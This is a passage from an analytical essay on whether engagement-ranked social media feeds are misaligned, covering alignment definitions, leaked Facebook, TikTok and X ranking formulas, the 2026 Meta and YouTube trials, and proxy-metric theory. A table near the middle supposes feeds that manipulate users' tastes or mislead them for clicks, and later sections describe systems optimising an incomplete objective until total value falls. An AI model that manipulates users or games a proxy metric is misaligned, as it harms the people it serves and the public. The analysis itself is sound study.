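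O'Reilly argues that executives and boards, who are supposed to restrain the corporation, often fail because companies pay them in stock options, which gives them the same reward function as the corporation. Even internet companies that began with high ideals gave in to the profit objective, building addictive products and spreading division. He expects AI systems to inherit the objectives of the corporations that own them.

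O'Reilly's other examples support the view that feeds did what their operators asked. Purdue Pharma marketed the opioid OxyContin as non-addictive and lobbied to limit warnings about its risks. If companies behave this way without AI, AI is not needed to explain why a social media company would keep a profitable but harmful product. Korinek's Brookings article adds that AI can make the damage worse, because it lets a corporation pursue a single objective such as engagement far more efficiently.

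O'Reilly still sees an alignment problem, but in his account the misaligned optimiser is the corporation, and the feed is one of its instruments. He wants AI developers to train models to balance several goals instead of maximising one. Profit would be like petrol on a road trip, which the driver has to monitor but which is not the purpose of the trip. He also calls for developers to register powerful models and submit to regular disclosure and audits.

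The comparison explains a company's general direction better than its particular choices. All the large platform companies sought profit, so profit alone cannot explain why one gave extra weight to comments and another to viewing time, or why a company changed its formula from one year to the next. Managers made those decisions and could have made others while still trying to make money.

Mazzucato and Strauss (2024) argue that large technology firms maximise shareholder value by maximising engagement, but that short-term profits often override longer-term business objectives. Where that happens, the strong form of the operator reading is harder to defend, because a firm that damages its own future has not fully got what it wanted.

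### Whether the owner is the only principal

The main reply to the operator reading is that alignment was never meant to be with the owner alone. In 2025, a writer on LessWrong asked whether X's feed was misaligned or only "aligned to their own motives". The same writer asked whether alignment was an idealistic programme that expected too much of companies, or had always been about making AI obey its corporate controllers.

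Definitions of alignment in the field differ on whose wishes AI should follow. Christiano's refers to an operator. Korinek and Balwit contrast it with a 2004 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who wanted AI to follow "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", which is broader than the wishes of one company. They also find definitions that don't make clear who "we" are. Russell worries about machines whose objectives are "imperfectly aligned with our own", and Brian Christian, author of *The Alignment Problem*, wants models to "do what we want". The reply is therefore right that many people had more than the owner in mind, but wrong if taken to mean that nobody used the word in the narrower way.

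The online forum post *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* asks whether a system should be aligned with whoever bought it, whoever uses it most or whoever it affects most. For a feed, these could be a company, a teenager who scrolls for six hours a day, and a politician who has never used the app but receives threats from its users.

Gabriel and Keeling (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, propose an account of alignment with four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. Although their subject is AI assistants, they call technologies that optimise for engagement at the expense of users' well-being the most prominent example of misalignment "in the wild". They count a system as misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at the expense of another in any of six ways, or if it harms users or society without benefiting anyone. The table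 below gives a hypothetical feed for each of these eight cases.

| Type of misalignment | A feed that would fit |
|---|---|
| AI system favoured over user | It changes people's tastes so that they become easier to satisfy |
| AI system favoured over society | It misleads users to earn more clicks, and they spread the falsehoods to others |
| User favoured over society | It helps users to enjoy themselves by tormenting strangers |
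| Developer favoured over user | It keeps people watching past the point they would choose, to sell more advertising |
| Developer favoured over society | It earns money from outrage that damages public institutions |
| Society favoured over user | It hides lawful posts that users want, for the sake of national security |
| User harmed, nobody favoured | A fault hides urgent messages from friends |
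| Society harmed, nobody favoured | It inflames a local conflict and drives advertisers away |

The operator reading describes a feed that favours its developer over users or society. Gabriel and Keeling can accept that description and still call the feed misaligned. Their list also distinguishes harm that profited the company from harm that benefited nobody, which people often treat as the same when they call feeds misaligned.

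The four parties do not have equal standing. Suppose a feed protects its users' privacy so well that the company cannot make money from it. Gabriel and Keeling say that such a system might be aligned but not commercially viable. They treat the lost revenue as a practical problem that need not count against the system ethically.

Much depends on the word "disproportionately". A feed that shows one advertisement for every ten posts favours its developer a little, but few people would call it misaligned. Gabriel and Keeling think intuition is often enough to recognise a disproportionate case. For other cases, they appeal to principles reached through fair public deliberation. Without such principles, two people could agree on everything a feed does and still disagree about whether it is aligned. In the abstract of a later talk, *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel argues that telling AI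 to follow human intentions gives it too little guidance when several parties are involved, and that the usual justification for this instruction is of the wrong kind.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, goes further, arguing that alignment is always relative to a particular principal. Misalignment can come from a badly specified objective, a lack of information about what the system is doing, or a conflict between the people it affects. LaCroix considers the idea of complete alignment with every relevant principal incoherent for a sufficiently complex system. On this view, the question of whether a feed is aligned is incomplete until someone specifies which principal it should be aligned with.

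A company could accept all of this and still ask why it should put its users first. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, suggests an answer for AI assistants, based on the law and ethics of fiduciaries, such as trustees, who must act in someone else's interest. A developer has discretionary control over things central to a user's welfare, and users cannot adequately protect themselves. If the developer also designs its product to appear to act on the user's behalf, and the user reasonably relies on that, Lange argues that the developer owes the user loyalty, care, good faith and candour. It can breach these duties even if no user is harmed.

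It is unclear whether the argument extends to feeds. Users cannot see how a platform ranks posts or check that it serves their interests, and they may return to it daily for years. But Lange's test is whether the company has undertaken to act for the user, and the label "For You" is a fairly weak promise to do so. A video app does not usually present itself as an adviser or a friend. The legal scholar Jack Balkin had already proposed treating digital services as "information fiduciaries", though Lange notes that other scholars have disputed the idea at length. If such a duty did apply, the public-firm gap would be more than a difference of interests, because a company that put its advertising revenue ahead of its users would be breaking an obligation to them.

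### Which disagreements are about words

Much of the dispute disappears when each standard is applied to the two versions of Mark.

| Standard | Mark learns of the polarisation and carries on | Mark is dismayed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct alignment | Aligned | Misaligned |
| Social alignment | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Designers' intent | Aligned, if accepting an effect counts as intending it | Misaligned |
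| Four-party account | Misaligned | Misaligned |

The standards lead to the same verdict if Mark is dismayed, but to different verdicts if he carries on. That disagreement is about wording, because everyone accepts the same account of what the system did, who gained and who lost. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues avoid it by naming what each feed is aligned with. They call X's ordinary feed "engagement-aligned" and their own version "value-aligned".

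Which Mark the real companies resemble and which gap caused the harm are both questions of fact. One way to separate the possibilities is to imagine giving a company a feed that does exactly what its managers would want after seeing all the consequences. If the harm disappears, it came from a poor metric or a system that failed to follow the metric. If the harm remains, it came from the gap between the public and the firm. The dismayed Mark's new feed would stop polarising people, but the other Mark's would not.

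The weak form of the operator reading falls in between, because the company would give up some viewing time to reduce hostility, but only a little. Suppose a change to the feed would remove a fifth of hostile posts but reduce viewing time by 2%. If the company would give up at most 0.5% for that result, it would reject the change. If researchers found a way to achieve the same reduction for 0.4%, the company would adopt it voluntarily. A government could also tax or penalise the harm until the company preferred to lose the 2%. Under the strong form, where the company would give up nothing, only the government's approach would work.

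Korinek and Balwit's remedies for social misalignment therefore come mostly from outside the firm. They include bans, minimum standards, rights that injured people can enforce in court, and taxes whose revenue could go to those who bear the harm. For direct misalignment, they recommend better ways to determine, convey and implement the operator's goals. In the Brookings article, Korinek proposes a federal AI Control Council to address both kinds of misalignment. It would fund research into controlling AI systems and could audit and regulate the companies that run them.

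Some remedies would help with either kind of failure. Korinek and Balwit suggest that rules imposed directly on AI systems could restrain a careless company and guide a well-meaning but inexperienced one. They also recommend impact assessments, modelled on those that governments require for building a motorway or an oil pipeline. With an assessment, the dismayed Mark would learn about the polarisation sooner. Assessments would also deal with a company that has avoided finding out what its feed does. Such a company does not meet the premise that the firm learned of the harm, but its incentives may explain its ignorance, since it would have to fund the investigation while the harm from not investigating falls mostly on other people.

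## What the companies told their systems to maximise, and what they knew

Most of the evidence about what companies wanted from their feeds comes from leaked documents and emails that courts forced them to hand over. Leakers and opposing lawyers selected much of this evidence, so the worst documents are better known than the typical ones. Even so, the evidence is detailed enough to test whether the companies chose their objectives, learned of harm and carried on.

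### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, by which he meant mainly exchanges between friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on the site, but thought that time would be better for them. In September 2021 Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported a second motive in the Wall Street Journal, drawing on documents leaked by Frances Haugen. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

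The company measured the new goal with points.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message, reshare or event RSVP | 30 |

It then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before that adjustment, two long comments counted as much as 60 likes, whether the comments were friendly or hostile.

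The premise that the firm chose its objective is therefore well supported in Facebook's case. The chief executive announced the goal of encouraging conversations that people would find meaningful, and his staff created a points system for it. But the points measured only how much people interacted.

Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, later complained to Facebook that the change rewarded divisive posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that the change was pushing them towards negative campaigning, and one Polish party's team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. Facebook's own researchers concluded that the change had unhealthy effects on news and politics. They found that misinformation and toxic or violent posts were unusually common among reshares.

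Anna Stepanov led a Facebook team that proposed remedies. The company's formula gave extra weight to posts it predicted would be reshared in long chains, and removing that weight reduced the spread of false posts in tests. In spring 2020 Facebook removed it for posts about civic matters and health, but Zuckerberg resisted doing the same for everything else. According to Stepanov's notes, he was open to a test, but the company would not launch the change if it meant a material loss of MSI (meaningful social interactions). More than a year later, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts.

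This is close to the weak form of the operator reading. It is also good evidence of what the company knew, because the warning reached Zuckerberg, who had the power to act on it. However, the notes contain Stepanov's account of Zuckerberg's position, not Zuckerberg's own words.

Executives sometimes objected to changes for reasons other than engagement. In 2020 Horwitz and Deepa Seetharaman reported in the Wall Street Journal on an earlier proposal, "Sparing Sharing", to reduce the reach of posts favoured by a small group of hyperactive users. Joel Kaplan, the company's policy chief, objected that it could be unfair to innocent enthusiasts, such as a Girl Scout troop promoting its cookies. Zuckerberg approved the proposal at a fifth of its intended strength and reportedly asked staff not to bring him anything like it again. Employees also argued about the ethics of the whole system in internal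 papers, including one entitled "Is Ranking Good?" The Knight First Amendment Institute now suggests these papers as discussion material.

The weight on angry reactions has a different history, which Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reconstructed in the Washington Post in October 2021. In 2017 Facebook began to count every reaction emoji, including the angry face, as worth five likes. One employee warned that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that it was possible. The company cut the weight to four likes in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight to one and a half likes in 2020, and that September it set the weight on anger to zero.

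Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, with no measurable drop in their activity on Facebook. The company had tolerated this harm for at least a year after confirming it. This fits poorly with the strong form of the operator reading, since Facebook did eventually make a change that reduced harm without reducing activity. It also shows that a company can keep a harmful setting because it has overestimated how much activity it would lose by changing it.

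Facebook responded in 2021 that a ranking change had not created the world's divisions, and that partisan hostility in the United States had been growing for decades before the company existed. It also said it had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since 2016 and had 40,000 people working on them. Spending on that scale is evidence against the idea that the company was indifferent. However, much of that work consists of finding and removing posts that break the rules, which the company can expand every year without changing the ranking formula.

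### TikTok's formula and X's code

TikTok's objective is easier to state. In December 2021 Ben Smith of the New York Times described a leaked document called "TikTok Algo 101", which the company's engineers in Beijing had written for colleagues without technical training. TikTok confirmed that it was genuine. The engineers gave the ultimate goal as more daily active users, and said they pursued it through two closely related measures, retention and time spent. They also gave a simplified version of the ranking formula:

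score = (P(like) × value of a like) + (P(comment) × value of a comment) + (expected playing time × value of playing time) + (P(play) × value of a play)

This formula has the same structure as the one in the opening section, with an added term for predicted watch time. The document did not give the values, so we can't tell how much a minute of viewing counts relative to a comment. The engineers worried that users who saw too many videos of one kind would get bored and close the app, so they described ways to add variety and keep people coming back.

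In October 2024, Kentucky's attorney general filed a lawsuit against TikTok with faulty redactions, which let public radio journalists read hidden passages about what the company knew. TikTok's researchers had linked compulsive use to anxiety and to losses of memory, empathy and analytical skill. The company had introduced a tool that prompted teenagers to stop after an hour. In tests, the tool reduced their average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, and a project manager wrote that reducing time spent was not the goal. Staff planned to judge the tool partly by whether press coverage improved public trust in TikTok.

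TikTok replied that the lawsuit quoted its documents selectively and out of context. The research described a correlation, which does not prove that the app caused the problems. But the company had good reason to investigate, and it seems to have kept a safety measure that it knew hardly affected the behaviour in question.

X has published more about its formula than its rivals have, but less about its reasons. In 2023, when it was still called Twitter, the company released the weights it gave to each predicted reaction. A like was worth 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. A reply that the post's author then engaged with was worth 75, or 150 likes, and a report was worth −369. The company wrote in the accompanying notes that engineers had first set the weights so that each predicted reaction contributed about equally to the average score, which is an innocent explanation for some very large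 weights. It added that they had since adjusted the weights to improve the platform's metrics, which confirms that the company tuned the formula to serve its own targets. In JOPR's reading of the August 2026 code, a like is again worth 0.5.

X's owner, Elon Musk, has described the company's goal as "unregretted user-seconds", meaning time people are later glad they spent. In January 2025 he wrote that the feed was promoting too much negativity, which increased total time but not unregretted time, and he promised a change. If unregretted time was really the goal, X was missing it, because likes and replies contain little information about regret. Nikita Bier later said that changing the feed's weights had cut ragebait, which suggests that the company could change the result once it tried. His account came well over a year after Musk's post, and X has not published an explanation of why the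 larger change took so long.

### Time-spent goals at Meta and YouTube

In 2026, American court cases added a large body of evidence about YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The first major trial opened in Los Angeles early in the year. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian called Kaley, or K.G.M. in court papers, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said she had become addicted and that this had worsened her depression and body dysmorphia, a distorted and distressing view of one's own appearance. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

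Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jury a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg said his goal for the next year was to increase the time users spent by 12%, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). Other exhibits concerned children below Instagram's minimum age of 13. WYSU's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026), an NPR report, describes a document with a goal of increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram. In 2018 someone at Meta wrote that to win big with teenagers, the company had to bring them in as "tweens". By 2020 Meta had found that 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to its apps.

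Zuckerberg testified that Meta had dropped its time targets and now focused on "utility and value". *Takeaways*, a CNN account of the hearing by Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, describes two later documents that complicate this claim. In one, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that his personal "stretch goal" was to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent. The other, a 2022 list of "milestones", listed the average user's time on Instagram as rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg said the milestones were not goals, only what the company expected to see if it did good work.

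A forecast is different from a target, since a shop can forecast its sales without ordering staff to increase them. The difference matters less if managers treat a missed forecast as a failure, and we can't tell from the document's label whether they did. Zuckerberg also said that time spent was a proxy for how well Instagram was doing against its competitors. A company that uses time spent this way has some reason to prefer changes that increase it, even if no team has a formal target.

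YouTube moved from counting clicks to counting watch time, then set what it called a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering, defended the goal in court. According to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026), he said YouTube was designed to give people the most value, not to maximise the time they spent watching, and that it would regard endless scrolling as a failure of its recommendations. Lanier showed him company documents that made viewer engagement a priority, and pointed out that his pay rose with the share price.

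Goodrow's two claims are compatible with a time target if people watch more of what they value, which is presumably why YouTube chose the metric. But an hour that a viewer regrets counts towards the billion-hour target as much as any other.

### What the two companies knew

Lanier produced internal YouTube documents that cited outside research on the harmful effects of watching too much video. Others discussed the platform's addictive features, according to ABA Journal's *On witness stand, YouTube VP says his kids watch 5 to 6* (2026). Goodrow denied that YouTube was addictive and said his children watched five to six hours a day across the platforms. He agreed that children should not lose sleep over videos, and said this was why YouTube had introduced viewing timers and prompts to take a break.

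Meta consulted experts on Instagram's beauty filters, which can imitate the effects of plastic surgery, and the experts agreed that the filters contributed to girls' problems with body image. Zuckerberg kept the filters available but decided that Instagram would not recommend them. His stated reason was freedom of expression, not profit, and he told the court that a ban would have been "paternalistic". An employee with two teenage daughters had written to him that she respected the decision but did not think it was right. The decision concerned a feature, not ranking, but it meets the premises about knowledge and persistence almost exactly.

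More documents appeared in August, when California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland. The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'* reports a 2016 email that gave Instagram's overall company goal as "teen time spent". The headline comes from an internal study of long-term retention, which found that people who started younger were more valuable to the app. In Los Angeles, Zuckerberg had testified that teenagers brought in less than 1% of Instagram's revenue because most have little money to spend. The study suggests that they were still commercially valuable because they were likely to keep using the app.

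The states also showed the results of a 2021 survey in which Meta asked 13- to 15-year-olds about one week on the platform. In it, 27% said they had witnessed bullying, 13% had received unwanted sexual advances and 8.4% had seen content about self-harm. In a separate survey on how teenagers felt after using the apps, one in five said they felt worse, and Meta's lawyers pointed to the 41% who felt positive. Neither figure shows how the apps affected teenagers, because there was no comparison group. But the first survey gave Meta specific information about what young people were encountering, including sexual advances, which are a problem at that age whether or not a controlled trial has measured their effects.

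The states' first witness was Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who later returned to Instagram as a consultant on well-being. Associated Press' *Trial for Meta begins with states arguing its platforms preyed on vulnerability* (2026) reports his testimony that engineers had very good ideas for keeping eating disorder content away from young users, but that internal review reduced them to "a little pebble that didn't make a difference". He also said Meta was extremely good at reducing a metric when it chose to. If he is right, the obstacle was the company's priorities, not its ability to control its systems. Béjar is a committed critic who has testified against Meta in three trials, and the review documents would be needed to show why the ideas were weakened.

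Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, accepted that some teenagers struggle to manage their time, but argued that research shows no clear link between adolescents' use of social media and lower well-being. He described the time-management tools Meta introduced in 2018 and the Teen Accounts it launched in 2024. He presented both sides as wanting Meta to improve but disagreeing about how.

Zuckerberg's main defence was commercial. According to WYSU, he asked why people would keep using a product if they were not having a good experience. The argument works for harms that users notice and blame on the app, such as a feed full of spam. It is less convincing for a 14-year-old who cannot stop scrolling at midnight, and it does not cover people harmed by what somebody else reads.

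### The verdicts

On 25 March the Los Angeles jury found against both companies. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), jurors found that Meta had been negligent in the design or operation of Instagram, and that this negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing harm to K.G.M. They also found that Meta knew, or should reasonably have known, that Instagram was dangerous or likely to be dangerous to minors. They reached the same findings about YouTube in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). Good Morning America reports that ten of the twelve jurors sided with the plaintiff on every question about negligence and failure to warn.

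The jury's answer on whether the companies "should have known" does not establish that they did know, which the operator reading requires, although the exhibits might. The companies' lawyers argued that no scientific evidence showed social media to be the sole cause of Kaley's illness, and Meta blamed her difficult childhood. But jurors did not have to decide that social media was the only cause, or even the main one, because a substantial factor can be one among several.

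Google's lawyer told jurors that the plaintiff had averaged 29 minutes a day on YouTube over the previous five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *YouTube Lawyer Sees No Addiction From Half Hour of Videos* (2026). That is a reasonable point about her recent use, but it leaves out about nine earlier years of use, starting when she was a child.

The jury awarded $3 million in damages and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It then recommended another $3 million in punitive damages after finding that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. In California, "malice" covers both intent to injure and despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. The finding is stronger than negligence and implies some awareness of the danger. It doesn't establish that either company wanted to hurt anyone, since the jury could have reached it on conscious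 disregard alone.

Nobody asked the jurors whether a ranking system had done what its engineers intended. The verdict concerns one person and does not isolate the effect of the ranking formula, because the case was about design as a whole, including autoplay, endless scrolling and beauty filters. In early June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports.

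The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe found against Meta and ordered it to pay $375 million. MLex reports that New Mexico's attorney general had brought claims about online safety and addictive design, and that the jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law. By August, The Next Web put the total in that case at $942 million. The state was suing on behalf of the public under a different legal theory, so the much larger sum does not mean much stronger proof that feeds cause illness. A company can break consumer law by misleading people about a product that works as it intended.

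Some of the sharpest critics of the verdicts have no sympathy for Meta. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), argues that the verdicts could make Section 230 irrelevant. This part of a 1996 American law protects websites from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs avoided it by suing over design instead of content, but Masnick thinks the two cannot be separated. He imagines an Instagram with the same autoplay, scrolling and recommendations on which every video shows paint drying. Nobody would be addicted to it, he argues, so the harm must depend on the posts. He also warns that if every choice about how to present posts can lead to a lawsuit, small forums will be exposed along with Meta. The law professor Eric Goldman, whom Masnick quotes, also thinks there is no real line between design decisions and publishing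 decisions.

The paint example shows that design needs content to do harm. Design can still contribute to the harm, because two feeds could draw on the same posts and show a vulnerable teenager very different selections. A ranking system chooses among posts, so Masnick and Goldman are right that a court cannot judge the choice without considering what it selects. Whether the law should protect that choice is a separate question from who made it. Masnick agrees with the plaintiffs about who made it, and accuses Meta of having put growth metrics ahead of users' safety for years.

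### The August settlement

The Oakland case ended without a verdict. On 26 August, eight days after the trial opened, Meta settled with 51 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal that day. The jury was only advisory, so the judge would have decided liability herself even if it had reached a verdict. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) notes that Zuckerberg never took the stand.

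The size of the payment doesn't show how guilty Meta was either. The states estimated that Meta could realistically lose around $200 billion, and a company that saw even a one-in-ten chance of losing that much would have had reason to pay $17 billion. About $5 billion of the total depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. Meta will pay over ten years, so the annual cost is under 1% of its 2025 revenue, which Newsday gives as $201 billion.

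The settlement described in California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) includes a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block from midnight to 6am, and only a parent can lift either. Meta must also hide the number of likes from teenagers, offer a feed without personalisation and stop minors from using filters that imitate cosmetic procedures. Zuckerberg had called it paternalistic to ban these filters.

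Most of these terms limit how long teenagers use the feed without changing its objective. The two-hour limit is more than twice the 46 minutes that Meta projected for its average Instagram user, so it will mainly affect heavy users. Teenagers can switch to a chronological feed, but it is not the default. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jennifer King of Stanford, who points out that the settlement does not address infinite scroll. An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies, but the auditor's recommendations are not binding.

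### Intended, accepted and unforeseen harm

The evidence supports different verdicts on different harms, and some of it is much weaker than the rest.

| | Clearest examples | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | More time on Instagram for teenagers and for 10-year-olds | The goals did not separate time that users valued from time they regretted |
| Foreseen and accepted | Facebook's extra credit for long reshare chains after spring 2020; Instagram's beauty filters; TikTok's ineffective time limit | Some of the evidence is one employee's notes or an opponent's selection of documents |
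| Unforeseen | European parties turning to negative posts after Facebook's 2018 change | An employee had raised a related risk in 2017 |

Executives wanted users to spend more time on the platforms and be more active there. No exhibit or leaked document described here shows an executive hoping that users would become depressed or hate their neighbours. But if the time itself is the harm, as with a child who is up half the night, then the company was aiming at something very close to the harm. The goal for 10-year-olds is the hardest to defend, because Instagram's own rules barred them from the platform.

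A harm can also move from one row to another. The risk from the weight Facebook gave the angry-face reaction was only a possibility that two employees had discussed, until the company's data scientists confirmed it in 2019. Each month the company left the weight positive after that, it was either choosing to do so or failing to decide.

YouTube's intent is harder to judge. Its staff cited research on excessive viewing, and the company responded with timers and reminders while keeping autoplay. That could be a sincere attempt to let people watch as much as they wanted and no more, or a token measure that left in place the system it had built to reach a billion hours of viewing a day. Records of how YouTube expected the timers to affect total watch time, and whether it would have kept them if they had cut it substantially, would help decide between the two.

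## Where engagement metrics failed the companies themselves

YouTube reached its target of a billion hours of viewing a day, but viewing hours have no value to a company in themselves. Its owners presumably want lasting profit, and engagement is a proxy for it. If pursuing that proxy sometimes damaged the business, the operator reading is incomplete, and part of the blame belongs to the gap between what the firm wanted and what it measured, however much the public also suffered.

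### Rewarding what can be measured

The management scholar Steven Kerr described this problem in 1975, long before social media feeds existed. His article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* is about organisations whose rewards encourage something other than what they want. Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but promote them for their research. Professors who neglect their teaching are responding sensibly to those rewards, so the fault lies mainly with whoever set them.

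In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Suppose a call-centre employee has ten hours to divide between answering more calls and solving callers' problems, and the firm can count only the calls. An hour spent answering more calls is worth 1 to the firm, and an hour spent solving problems is worth 2. If the firm pays only for the number of calls, the employee spends all ten hours on answering more of them and the firm gets 10. If the firm pays a flat wage and the employee splits the time evenly, the firm gets 5 + (2 × 5) = 15.

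The flat wage does better only if the employee is willing to work hard without a bonus. An employee who worked six hours, again split evenly, would produce 9, and the firm would do better paying for calls.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a paper on AI risk, notes that choosing a reward function for an AI system is closely related to this problem. But an employee paid a flat wage may still look after quality out of professional pride, and a ranking model has no such motive. The company therefore has to find a better measure, limit how far the system optimizes the one it has, or leave part of the decision to people.

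In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out what happens when a system optimises an incomplete objective, using a feed as their example. The feed's designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and values the feed at the sum of its scores on all four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of these scores can add up to at most 100. The designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, since well-being in particular is extremely hard to measure. The table applies these rules to invented scores.

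| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | What the system maximises | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| Partway | 4 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 19.5 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The number the system maximises rises throughout. The total value first rises nearly to its maximum of 20, then falls below where it started. A designer who checked partway would conclude that the objective was good.

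The loss in this example is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, more generally, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes the total value below any given level. They assume that more of each attribute is always better, that the attributes compete for limited resources, and that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall very low, and the system must keep optimising the same objective until it reaches the highest value the constraints allow.

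Real companies break the last assumption whenever they change a formula. Users can also leave, which eventually lowers revenue, so a feed cannot always sacrifice their well-being without affecting the metric it maximises. The theorem is evidence that early success with a metric does not guarantee later success, but it is weaker evidence that any particular feed is heading for disaster.

The theorem also doesn't show whose loss it is. If the company values the total, the fall from 19.5 to 14.1 is a loss to the company and belongs to the firm-metric gap. A company that cared only about revenue would welcome the result in the last row, and the loss would belong to the public-firm gap.

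One remedy in the paper is to stop the system from changing anything its objective omits. Another is to keep updating the objective so that it always contains the attributes where improvement is currently worth most for the resources used. In the example, these are the attributes with the lowest scores, so the designer would start with revenue and quality, then switch to diversity or well-being when either fell behind. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updating the objective works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. But the designer must also be able to see how every attribute is doing, including those that were too difficult to put in the objective. A company that cannot measure its users' well-being may not know when to switch.

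### YouTube's views, hours and stars

In a 2012 notice to video makers, YouTube said it had previously designed its search and suggestion features to drive views, and that this had rewarded videos that attracted clicks over videos that people watched. The result was clickbait, meaning titles and thumbnails that promise something the video doesn't deliver.

On YouTube's blog in 2021, Cristos Goodrow described someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. They click on what seems to be the match, find a person in a bedroom talking about it, and try another video with the same result. Goodrow explained in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* that the algorithm counted each of these disappointments as a success. It recorded another view each time it misled a viewer.

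YouTube realised in 2011 that a click did not mean someone had watched the video, and on 15 March 2012 it made watch time the deciding factor in recommendations. Views immediately fell by 20%, but the company kept the change and reported that total viewing time rose straight away. A firm that wanted views for their own sake would not have accepted that loss, so this is a clear case of a metric that failed its operator even though the system had done exactly what the formula specified.

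The new metric suited the company's commercial aims much better. Viewers were watching 4 billion hours a month, but the average household watched several hours of television a day, and YouTube told video makers it had a lot of growing to do before becoming the most important medium in people's lives. Longer viewing also gave the company more chances to earn money. Efrati's *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts* dates the billion-hours goal to the autumn of 2012 and describes it as a tenfold increase, equal to about a fifth of the time people spent watching television. By 2014 the company was a third of the way there, according to MediaPost's *How YouTube's Big Goal Backfired*. Goodrow's *You know what’s cool?* announced that it had reached the goal in 2016.

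Watch time had its own faults. Goodrow later admitted that he sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, and said the company did not want viewers to regret the time they spent watching. YouTube now surveys viewers and calculates "valued watchtime", which counts only videos they rate four or five stars out of five. Few people fill in the surveys, so a model predicts the ratings everyone else would have given. YouTube checks these predictions against real answers that it keeps out of the training data.

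YouTube also had commercial reasons to look beyond hours watched. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, report that critics inside and outside YouTube blamed the focus on watch time for rewarding outlandish and offensive videos. Advertisers began a boycott in March 2017, and YouTube responded by removing advertisements from videos it considered questionable. Hours of viewing could therefore lose value if advertisers disliked what people were watching. The metric may not have caused the boycott, though, because a site with that many videos would probably have placed some advertisements beside offensive ones under any ranking formula.

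By 2019 YouTube had introduced two more internal metrics. One measured total time on the site, including time spent on comments, and the other was "quality watch time", which the company was still defining. Bergen and Shaw point out that such a vague measure could slow advertising revenue growth. A metric that better reflects the company's stated goals therefore does not always track its revenue better.

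Surveys can bring a metric closer to what users want, but they also fail to measure the effects on everyone else, and better predictions cannot fix that. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, examined the five latest videos from a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy and found more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes, so the channel's viewers were satisfied. Goodrow acknowledged the same problem with people who enjoy videos claiming that the Earth is flat, which is why YouTube also uses human evaluators to judge the quality of information.

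### Gains that turn into losses

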